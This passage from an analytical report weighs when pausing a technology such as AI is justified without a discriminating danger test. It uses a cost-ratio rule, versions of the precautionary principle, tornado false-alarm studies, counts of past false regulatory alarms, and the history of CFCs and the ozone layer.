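Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters in *Pause For Thought*, feared that an AI pause would become permanent, like other measures meant to be temporary, such as the moratorium on nuclear tests above ground and bans on genetic engineering. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, doubted that governments would keep up a policy that everyone agreed had become pointless. Both could be right, because people rarely agree that a policy has become pointless. In Alexander's summary, most of the debaters agreed that a pause would have to be temporary, because governments would struggle to enforce it once people could train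 powerful AI on a laptop. This only partly reassured Alexander, who thought people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California had in effect banned building houses. Scher and colleagues worry that a pause could break down too early, because world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

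Some recent work treats how a pause should end as a design problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the exit terms of existing treaties, describes what good conditions for relaxing an AI agreement would look like, and grades a list of candidates against that standard. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement does not, however, specify what should trigger a slowdown or end it. Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to the statement, because there is no criterion to test on the printing press, but anyone who wants to use the tools will have to supply one.

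## When is it right to stop a technology without a test that discriminates?

A criterion that flags every technology can't tell us which ones are dangerous, but acting on it isn't always a mistake. Homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing which houses will burn, because premiums are small and a fire could ruin them. Whether to pause a technology likewise depends on how much we would lose from a needless pause and how much harm a necessary one would prevent, neither of which is measured by a test's accuracy.

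### Weighing the two errors

Let *C* be the cost of pausing a benign technology, which consists mostly of the benefits that people go without in the meantime. Let *H* be the loss that people avert by pausing a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is *p*, a pause saves *pH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It saves more than it costs when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{H}.$$

The left side is the odds of danger, which a test result multiplies by its likelihood ratio. Suppose again that 1% of technologies are dangerous, so the odds start at 1 to 99. If *C* is a tenth of *H*, a pause is justified only if the odds reach 1 to 10, which takes a flag with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If *C* is a thousandth of *H*, odds of 1 to 1,000 are enough. An untested technology already exceeds that, so policymakers should pause it without waiting for a test. Only a negative result that cut the odds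 by a factor of about ten would change that decision.

The invented test from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, narrowly fails to change the decision in either case. A positive result raises the odds of danger to 1 to 11 and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 891, so the test can change the decision only if *C*/*H* lies between those two values. The table gives the net benefit of three policies for 1,000 technologies, 10 of them dangerous, when one needless pause counts as a loss of 1 unit.

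| Loss averted per dangerous technology (*H*) | Pause nothing | Pause everything | Pause what the test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −890 | −9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 801 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9,010 | 8,901 |

In the middle row, using the test is far better than either blanket policy. In the bottom row, pausing everything is best, because the one dangerous technology the test misses does more damage than 891 needless pauses.

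According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, scientists normally guard against false positives because a false finding distorts later work. But a regulator who wrongly declares a substance safe can cause a disaster, so several philosophers interpret precaution as a preference for false positives over false negatives in regulation. The ratio *C*/*H* gives how strong that preference should be.

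The rule is easy to abuse, because one can seem to strengthen the case for a pause just by assuming a larger *H*. But *p* has to be the probability of a loss of that size, and larger losses are presumably less likely. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, *pH* stays the same, so assuming the larger loss doesn't strengthen the case.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of reasoning into policy. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports variations on it in at least fourteen international documents and arranges the variations from weak to strong.

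Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, at a UN conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment just because the science isn't certain. The scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 dropped the conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

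Sunstein also adopts a list of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The weakest only allows regulation under uncertainty. The next requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Unless supporters of an activity can show that it presents no appreciable risk, the third version requires it to use the best available technology and the fourth prohibits it.

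The weak version of the precautionary principle rules out only the demand for certainty, so it isn't a criterion in this report's sense. Regulators who accept it could still set their cut-offs almost anywhere. Sunstein calls it a truism but a useful one, because in a 1998 poll nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly steps on global warming until its existence was certain. Martuzzi and Tickner (2004), in *The precautionary principle*, a book for the World Health Organization, defend the weak version with the examples of lead, tobacco and asbestos, where governments waited for convincing proof while people fell ill. These cases are good evidence that regulators had been demanding too much proof. But all three substances were dangerous, so the cases can't show how many harmless substances a more cautious regulator would have stopped.

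The strong version of the precautionary principle, as Sunstein defines it, requires regulating any activity that might endanger people or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs of regulation are high. This amounts to pausing without a test. That can be the right policy, as the bottom row of the table shows, and it is then reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, because only they have an incentive to produce the negative result that would change the decision. But the strong version applies whatever *C* is, so it would also require pausing everything in the top row, where pausing is the worst of the three policies.

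### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Daniel Steel gives an example in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Doctors give surgical patients antibiotics to prevent infection, but excessive use breeds resistant bacteria, which endanger other patients. Both harms are plausible and serious, so the strong version both requires and forbids the antibiotics.

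Sunstein thinks people seldom notice such contradictions because they look at one risk at a time. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. European regulators were more cautious than American ones about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease, and each side could describe its own choice as precaution.

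The economist Alan Randall, whose reply the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, accuses Sunstein of attacking a straw man. He argues that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The cost-ratio rule also avoids paralysis because it compares the two sides, but *C* has to include the dangers of the pause itself. If the paused technology would have prevented a disaster as large as the one people fear from it, *C* equals *H*, and the pause makes sense only if danger is more likely than not.

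The philosopher Neil Manson made the objection more formal in 2002. He broke versions of the precautionary principle down into a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. He used the name "catastrophe principle" for the version that calls for a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs anything they give up in this life. But God might punish people who choose their beliefs that way. Similarly, any remedy might itself lead to a catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle also recommends against every remedy it recommends. Mere possibility is also useless as a screening test, because every technology meets it.

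Martin Peterson, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out his argument. Peterson started from a version of the precautionary principle so weak that he thought no supporter could reject it. When two options each carry a non-negligible risk of equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the one whose risk is sufficiently lower. He also assumed that people's preferences form a complete and consistent ranking, and that people never prefer an option to another that does at least as well in every circumstance. His last assumption, the Archimedean condition, is that a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some change in the risk of a fatal one. Peterson proved that these assumptions contradict one another.

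Boyer-Kassem illustrates the conflict with two gambles adapted from Steel. The possible results are +10, +5, −5 and −10. In the first gamble, each has a probability of 25%. In the second, the probabilities are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. Both gambles average zero, so someone who simply weighs gains against losses is indifferent between them. Suppose −10 is a catastrophe. If the difference between a 25% and a 15% risk of it is big enough to count, precaution requires people to prefer the second gamble, which is incompatible with being indifferent.

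Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition, because people who call an outcome fatal mean that ordinary gains can't make up for it. He also points out that Peterson's framework needs a list of the possible outcomes. Some supporters of precaution think it matters most when nobody has such a list, as with CFCs before chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction survives even when people can't compare all outcomes or estimate all likelihoods. It requires only one pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable. This makes the theorem more general, but also closer to a restatement of the disagreement, since it amounts to the claim that nobody can forbid a kind of trade-off and also allow an instance of it. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, reaches a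 similar result and concedes that its meaning depends on the reader's prior commitments. The cost-ratio rule allows trade-offs, so Peterson's contradiction doesn't apply to it. Someone who refuses all such trade-offs also avoids the contradiction, but has to turn down every benefit, however large, that comes with a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe.

### Conditions on precaution

Other philosophers have tried to build discrimination into the principle. Many start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied without restrictions to a technology that might be dangerous, maximin always recommends a pause, however small *p* is, because going ahead could bring the loss *H*. Another rule, minimax regret, recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best available result. The regret is *C* for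 a needless pause and *H* for a missed danger, so this rule recommends a pause whenever *H* is larger than *C*. Neither rule uses *p*, so no test result short of certainty could affect either recommendation.

Maximin can also be far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first even if the second is 99% certain to yield 15. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions. The table lists them with an example of what each excludes.

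| Gardiner's condition | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence | Risks with a long statistical record, such as car accidents |
| People care little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees | New medicines for fatal diseases |
| The options that caution rejects could have unacceptable results | Job losses among ice deliverers |
| The feared outcomes are realistic | Manson's vengeful God |

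In the terms of the cost-ratio rule, the second condition keeps *C* small, the third makes *H* large and the fourth stops *p* from being negligible. A pause then looks right on almost any estimate of *p*, so it matters little that *p* is unknown. Steel's complaint is that different decision rules agree in such an easy case, so it doesn't show what to do when a condition fails, and most real policies involve hard trade-offs. Gardiner can answer that his conditions at least identify what people should argue about. He thinks the dispute over climate change is about whether the conditions hold. For AI, the second would be the most contentious, since anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the gains.

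Steel prefers to adjust the principle to each case. He requires a remedy to be proportionate to the threat, which means it must pass tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency excludes any remedy that the same version of the principle would also recommend against. For example, the principle can't justify a preemptive war such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 if no version can consistently recommend it. Efficiency excludes a remedy if a less costly one also passes the consistency test, so it rules out a ban when a chimney filter would be enough. Steel adds that uncertainty must not justify endless delay, which excludes any decision rule that can't be used without precise probabilities.

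To apply his principle, one chooses a safety target and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results. Suppose the remedy is a pause on AI and the standard requires only that irreversible harm be possible. AI might do such harm, but so might the pause, for instance by leaving AI to a secret and careless project. The principle would then rule out the pause too. A supporter of the pause has to raise the standard until the evidence of harm from AI meets it and the evidence of harm from the pause doesn't. If the evidence of serious harm is equally good on both sides, no such standard exists, and the principle can't support the pause.

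This check is demanding, but it compares a technology with its remedy, and a harmless technology can still fail it. In the 1450s, a ban on printing would have seemed consistent because anyone could have pointed to the danger of heretical books, but not documented the science that the ban would prevent.

### Harm that could end in ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a simpler dividing line. It reserves the principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and cause ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss such as human extinction. For local harm, even if severe, it recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

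They give two arguments for treating ruin differently. The first is that ruin destroys the entire future, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. In the cost-ratio rule, an infinite *H* makes *C*/*H* zero, so any probability of danger above zero is enough to justify stopping. The second is that small risks add up, because someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 rounds the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is 99.3%.

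But treating ruin as infinitely bad brings back Manson's problem, because stopping a technology might also have some minute chance of ending in ruin. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived natural variations for three billion years. They add that removing a threat is usually safer than adding a new intervention to counter it. That is a sensible default, but it fails for a technology that protects people against ruin, such as a means of deflecting asteroids.

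Taleb and colleagues' criterion does discriminate, and it sorts the four past technologies from the previous section better than the open letter's questions do. Nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy civilisation everywhere, while printing and radio had no obvious route to total ruin. CFCs are harder to place. A chemist in 1930 could have worked out that a very stable gas would leak, mix through the whole atmosphere and stay there. Taleb and colleagues believe analysts can recognise a systemic risk from such connections alone, without knowing what the harm will be. But the same reasoning would flag any other stable gas that industry releases in bulk, harmful or not, and it is easier to apply with hindsight.

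The paper itself flags genetically modified (GM) crops, because modified plants can cross with wild ones and nobody can then separate them. By 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were GM. Traditional breeding passes, according to the paper, because farmers changed plants slowly and harmful varieties died out locally. Nuclear power also passes, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and an accident's effects are far from global. But it passes only "in small quantities", which the paper does not define. Vaccines pass, as do antibiotics while their use remains limited.

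Two years later, the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) offered a rough test of the first of these verdicts. It assessed the claims for and against GM crops using two decades of evidence. It found no substantiated difference in risk to human health between the GM crops on sale and conventionally bred ones, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it added that subtle or long-term effects are inherently difficult to detect. If GM crops are benign, the ruin criterion has produced a false positive, and that error matters if governments act on it. In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled against GM crops on precautionary grounds, a decision that Read, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, called a worldwide landmark. The court set its ruling aside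 as moot the following year.

Taleb and colleagues had anticipated findings like the committee's. They argued that surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe, and that when the chance of ruin is small, only a very long history without harm is meaningful evidence of safety. The arithmetic supports them. If GM crops had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each year, 20 years without ruin would still be 99.8% likely, so the clean record would barely lower the odds that the crops are dangerous. Cutting those odds by a factor of ten would take about 23,000 years without ruin. The argument is weaker for their claims about health. If GM food were doing steady and substantial damage, two decades of data should have revealed some of it.

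But if a clean record can't count against Taleb and colleagues' criterion, it also can't count in its favour when the criterion clears something, so the verdicts have to rest on an understanding of how the harm would spread. The committee's report is a bigger problem for them here, because it found that newer techniques are blurring the once clear distinction between genetic engineering and conventional breeding. Taleb and colleagues need that distinction to flag genetic engineering while passing conventional breeding.

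### The cost of false alarms

So far *C* has covered only the paused technology. A needless pause may also make people less willing to act on the next warning. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn whether a tornado came.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different shares of false warnings. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was about as large as that of longer notice before a tornado arrives. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting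 more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Forecasters later moved their threshold anyway. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, one forecaster says their skill hasn't changed but they now use a higher threshold. In screening terms, they have moved along the same ROC curve, so they are more likely to miss a storm. Simmons told the newspaper there was merit in reducing false alarms.

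Lim, Liu and Egnoto's survey of residents of the south-eastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), didn't find this effect. Respondents didn't know how often local warnings were false, and the true rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers, but they couldn't observe why people died. False-alarm fatigue is therefore plausible but not settled, even for tornadoes. A pause also differs from a warning because governments can enforce it on people who ignore warnings, as long as legislators still take warnings seriously.

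Even a small loss of trust would change the threshold in the cost-ratio rule. Suppose that each needless pause reduces the loss people avert in the next real danger by a fraction *e*, and that this danger is just as large. The total loss from a needless pause is then *C* + *eH*, so the odds of danger have to exceed *C*/*H* + *e*. If *C*/*H* is 1/1,000 and *e* is 1%, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.011. The starting odds of 1 to 99 are about 0.0101, so the pause without a test is no longer worthwhile. Assuming a bigger catastrophe can't lower the threshold below *e*, because the loss from reduced trust grows in proportion to *H*.

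### Putting numbers on AI

Someone who wants to pause AI without a discriminating test has to show that *H* is large enough compared with *C*, and that the estimate of *p* has some basis. For a rough calculation with invented assumptions about AI, suppose that benign AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, and that dangerous AI would kill all 8 billion people. If AI is benign, each year of delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. The table gives the probability of danger above which a pause would save more lives than it loses.

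| Length of pause | If the pause is certain to prevent the disaster | If it has one chance in ten of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 20 years | 1.5% | 13% |

The shortest pause has the lowest thresholds but is the least likely to prevent anything, so the top-left figure is probably unrealistic. Many of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If that outcome meant human extinction, a 10% estimate would justify every pause in the table except the last. People who count future generations would set *H* many times higher, and those who expect AI to prevent pandemics or wars would do the same with *C*. Stewart's example of how hard such consequences are to estimate is the choice between slowing AI research to avoid extinction and speeding up improvements to millions of lives.

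The probability is less well supported than either cost. There is no record of superintelligent systems from which to calculate a base rate, and the survey collected opinions. A follower of Sunstein would suspect probability neglect, in which a terrible outcome stops people from asking how likely it is. Supporters of a pause reply that ignorance is no reassurance when the stakes are this high. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion is the view that people who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. An argument for pausing AI that depends on ambiguity aversion should weaken as research narrows the range of estimates, but one based on risk avoidance could hold even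 if the probabilities were precise.

Stewart discusses a way to combine trade-offs and precaution by applying them in sequence. The first step keeps every option that comes out best on at least one permissible estimate of the probabilities. A second rule, which can be precautionary, then chooses among the remaining options. Suppose that serious estimates of the odds of an AI disaster range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9, and that the trade-off favors the pause only if the odds are at least 1 in 67, as with the fully effective 20-year pause in the table. Pausing is best on the high estimates and continuing is best on the low ones, so both options remain after the first step, and a precautionary second rule favors the pause.

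The procedure allows for disagreement about the odds, but a single high estimate is enough to justify stopping a technology. If any estimate counts as permissible, the procedure gives much the same result as the strong precautionary principle, because nearly every new technology has had at least one critic who expected a catastrophe.

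## Have past alarms about technologies mostly been false?

If most past warnings about new technologies were false, another prediction of catastrophe is weak evidence of danger, and a government that had acted on every warning would have paused many technologies needlessly. A few researchers have tried to estimate how often past alarms were false by counting cases.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on warnings that governments had ignored. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such cases more thoroughly in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner updated that work in *The precautionary principle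 and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume, published in 2013.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The researchers searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments had regulated needlessly. Most came from a handful of books, several by opponents of heavy regulation. The list cites the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* for 28 cases and Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* for another 15.

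The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. High confidence means 67% to 95% on the scale they borrowed from the UN's climate panel. A ban, a restriction or a warning label counted as a measure, but a decision to study the problem further didn't. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and at individual journal articles only if they found neither.

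| Category | Why it belongs there | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Governments took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
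| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | It meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

The nitrites case shows why trade-offs have their own category. Nitrites in cured meat can form compounds that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture reduced the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. The critics had called the case an unfounded scare, but Hansen and Tickner seem right to call it smart risk management.

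Swine flu was the most dramatic of the four false positives. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. Officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, and officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. The flu strain didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

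That doesn't make the decision a bad one. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. By the cost-ratio rule of the previous section, a vaccine that prevented all such losses would have been worth buying if the odds of a pandemic were better than about 1 to 50, based on the 1957 losses, or 1 to 30, based on those of 1968. If it prevented only a quarter of them, the odds had to be better than about 1 to 13 or 1 to 7. Officials had some reason to think the odds were that good, because no new flu strain had yet appeared without a major epidemic. But they had an alternative that would have avoided the injuries. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, though others thought distribution would then take too long.

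The other three false positives concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that now seems irrelevant in humans. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to devastate the crop as it had in 1970. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

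Swine flu and corn blight are not technologies, so the study accepts only two false alarms about technologies, saccharin and food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives may do less lasting harm than false negatives, since regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. The swine flu alarm fits that description, but saccharin kept its warning label until 2000 and food irradiation was delayed for 15 years.

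### How much depends on the labels

The definition makes false positives hard to find because scientists seldom gather strong evidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". They also tended not to count a case as a false positive when expert bodies disagreed about it. By contrast, the "real risk" label requires a hazard and exposure to it, but no stated level of confidence.

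In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox thought that counting false positives was an excellent idea but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. He argued that their criteria label highly uncertain risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. By his account, they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. They also treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Such criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real, which would explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

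Some entries in the list support Cox. The list labels homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, a real risk as a cause of hardened arteries. People with high levels do have more heart disease, but by 2013 several large trials had lowered those levels with B vitamins without preventing heart attacks. The flavouring MSG is also labelled a real risk, although controlled trials have not found consistent reactions to it in food. Other labels seem too lenient. Mad cow disease is labelled "still out", though its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by the time the chapter appeared.

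Hansen and colleagues published a response to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number. They printed the full list with its labels so that others can repeat the sorting, and they remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. They also suspect that some of the allegations were strategic, since leaked documents show companies recruiting scientists to cast doubt on evidence against their products. This may explain why critics allege so many false alarms, but it doesn't show whether any particular alarm was false.

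Epidemiologists have had a similar debate about their own field. In 2008 one group claimed that epidemiology was especially prone to false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replied that the group had given few examples and that the practices it blamed can also produce false negatives.

Because the list is public, one can recount it under other rules.

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share false |
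|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 cases, as published | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Leave out undecided and unregulated cases | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Keep only real risks and false positives | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| Keep those two and add unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Keep all 88 and treat undecided and unregulated cases as false | 47 | 88 | 53% |

The published 5% is too low as an estimate of how often disputed alarms are false, because it counts 32 undecided cases as if they had come out in favour of the regulators. The 53% is too high because it counts them as false alarms. Leaving the undecided cases out is fairer, but this changes the result less than the choice of what to call an alarm. The scare over the MMR vaccine, for example, matters for judging how far to trust the next warning but not for judging over-regulation, because no government withdrew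 the vaccine. The 35% is still probably a little high for these labels, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

Cox's objection could change the overall result just as much. If 7 of the 28 cases counted as real risks proved harmless, false alarms would rise from 12.5% to 34% of the 32 decided cases.

### The cases that nobody listed

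The first section defined the false positive rate as the share of *benign* technologies that a criterion flags. None of these percentages measures that, because calculating it requires the number of benign technologies that never alarmed anyone, and the list includes none of them. Four false positives would mean a rate of 50% if there were four such technologies, but 1% if there were 396.

The list shows only what share of disputed alarms were false. It omits undisputed dangers such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because nobody writes books arguing that governments overreacted to them. Including them would lower the share of false alarms.

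The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite selection bias. Its first volume contains only warnings that governments had ignored, and its second contains mostly such warnings. Anyone who used the first volume as a reference set would conclude that regulators miss every danger. Hansen and Tickner's claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives therefore rests on comparing two collections compiled for different purposes. The claim may still be true, but neither collection can support it.

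The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample for his 2004 book, which J. W. Anderson reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur used 31 cases from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already collected because they were controversial, whether or not anyone thought the warnings unfounded. With about thirty years of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. That share is close to the 35% in the recount, which also includes alarms that led to no regulation. With so few cases, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 60%.

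The graders also disagree. The list of 88 cites Mazur's book for seven of its alleged false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner reject all seven and label two of them, mercury in fish and MSG, as real risks. If informed people still disagree when looking back over decades of research, nobody should expect a criterion's score on such cases to be precise.

Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the true warnings from the false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings were true more often than those that came amid other scares. Unusual efforts to gain publicity were about as common among true warnings as among false ones, which gives hype a likelihood ratio of about 1. Mazur found and measured these patterns in the same 31 cases, so they need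 checking on others. They would also have wrongly suggested that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about DDT and other pesticides, was a false alarm, because Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist, and her readers still remembered the scares over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries.

The source of a warning can be more informative than its content. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, compared two American protest movements of the 1950s, a left-wing one against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests and a right-wing one against adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Their arguments were almost interchangeable. Both objected that distant leaders were exposing whole populations, without their consent, to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large doses. Both warned that the poison would build up in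 living things, and both worried most about cancer.

Fallout did cause cancers. Fluoride at the recommended level looked safe by the 1990s, although in 2024 the US National Toxicology Program linked lower IQ in children to roughly twice the level that American authorities now recommend. A criterion based on the protesters' arguments would have flagged both for the same reasons. Mazur adds that when doctors and dentists endorsed fluoride in 1951, the evidence for its safety was so thin that he doubts regulators would approve it today on the same data. Fluoride's opponents therefore had better reason for caution than their reputation suggests, even if their alarm was mostly false.

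Historical counts can't help much in judging warnings of human extinction. Every such warning so far has been false or premature, but if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Mazur's valid warnings were about threats to health, none of which ended a civilisation, so his 58% can't be used as the probability that AI will end one.

### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which killed people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, looked for a gas that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and in 1928 his team made the first CFC refrigerant. Two years later he demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. The US Bureau of Mines exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to high concentrations over several weeks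 and reported little lasting harm.

The tests correctly showed that CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous at ordinary concentrations. But no test on an animal or a flame could detect damage that begins some 20 kilometres up, so their sensitivity to that danger was zero. A stricter cut-off wouldn't have helped, because the tests measured only flammability and toxicity.

The first clue looked harmless. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of the gases over the Atlantic and found it everywhere, in amounts suggesting that most of what industry had ever released was still in the air. He wrote in 1973 that it presented "no conceivable hazard". Two chemists at the University of California, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, then asked where the gas would eventually go. They worked out that it would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off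 chlorine atoms, and that the chlorine would attack ozone:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina published this in 1974.

The predicted ozone loss was still only a calculation, and the estimates kept changing. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed a loss. Someone who applied Hansen and Tickner's categories in 1984 would have had to classify the case as "the jury is still out", and might well have guessed that it would prove to be a false positive.

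In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted the loss, because the models left out reactions on polar cloud particles that turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to cut CFC production, in September 1987. In the same weeks, instruments on a research aircraft flying into the ozone hole measured the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In March 1988, it announced that it would phase CFCs out.

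Scientists identified a plausible mechanism for the harm from CFCs 44 years after the safety tests. They observed a large loss of ozone 11 years later, and took another two years to tie that loss firmly to chlorine. Some critics remained unconvinced even then. "Destruction of the ozone layer" is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, based on a 1994 book, while the European Environment Agency's first volume includes a chapter on CFCs as a case in which governments heeded a warning too late.

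### A pause that biologists lifted

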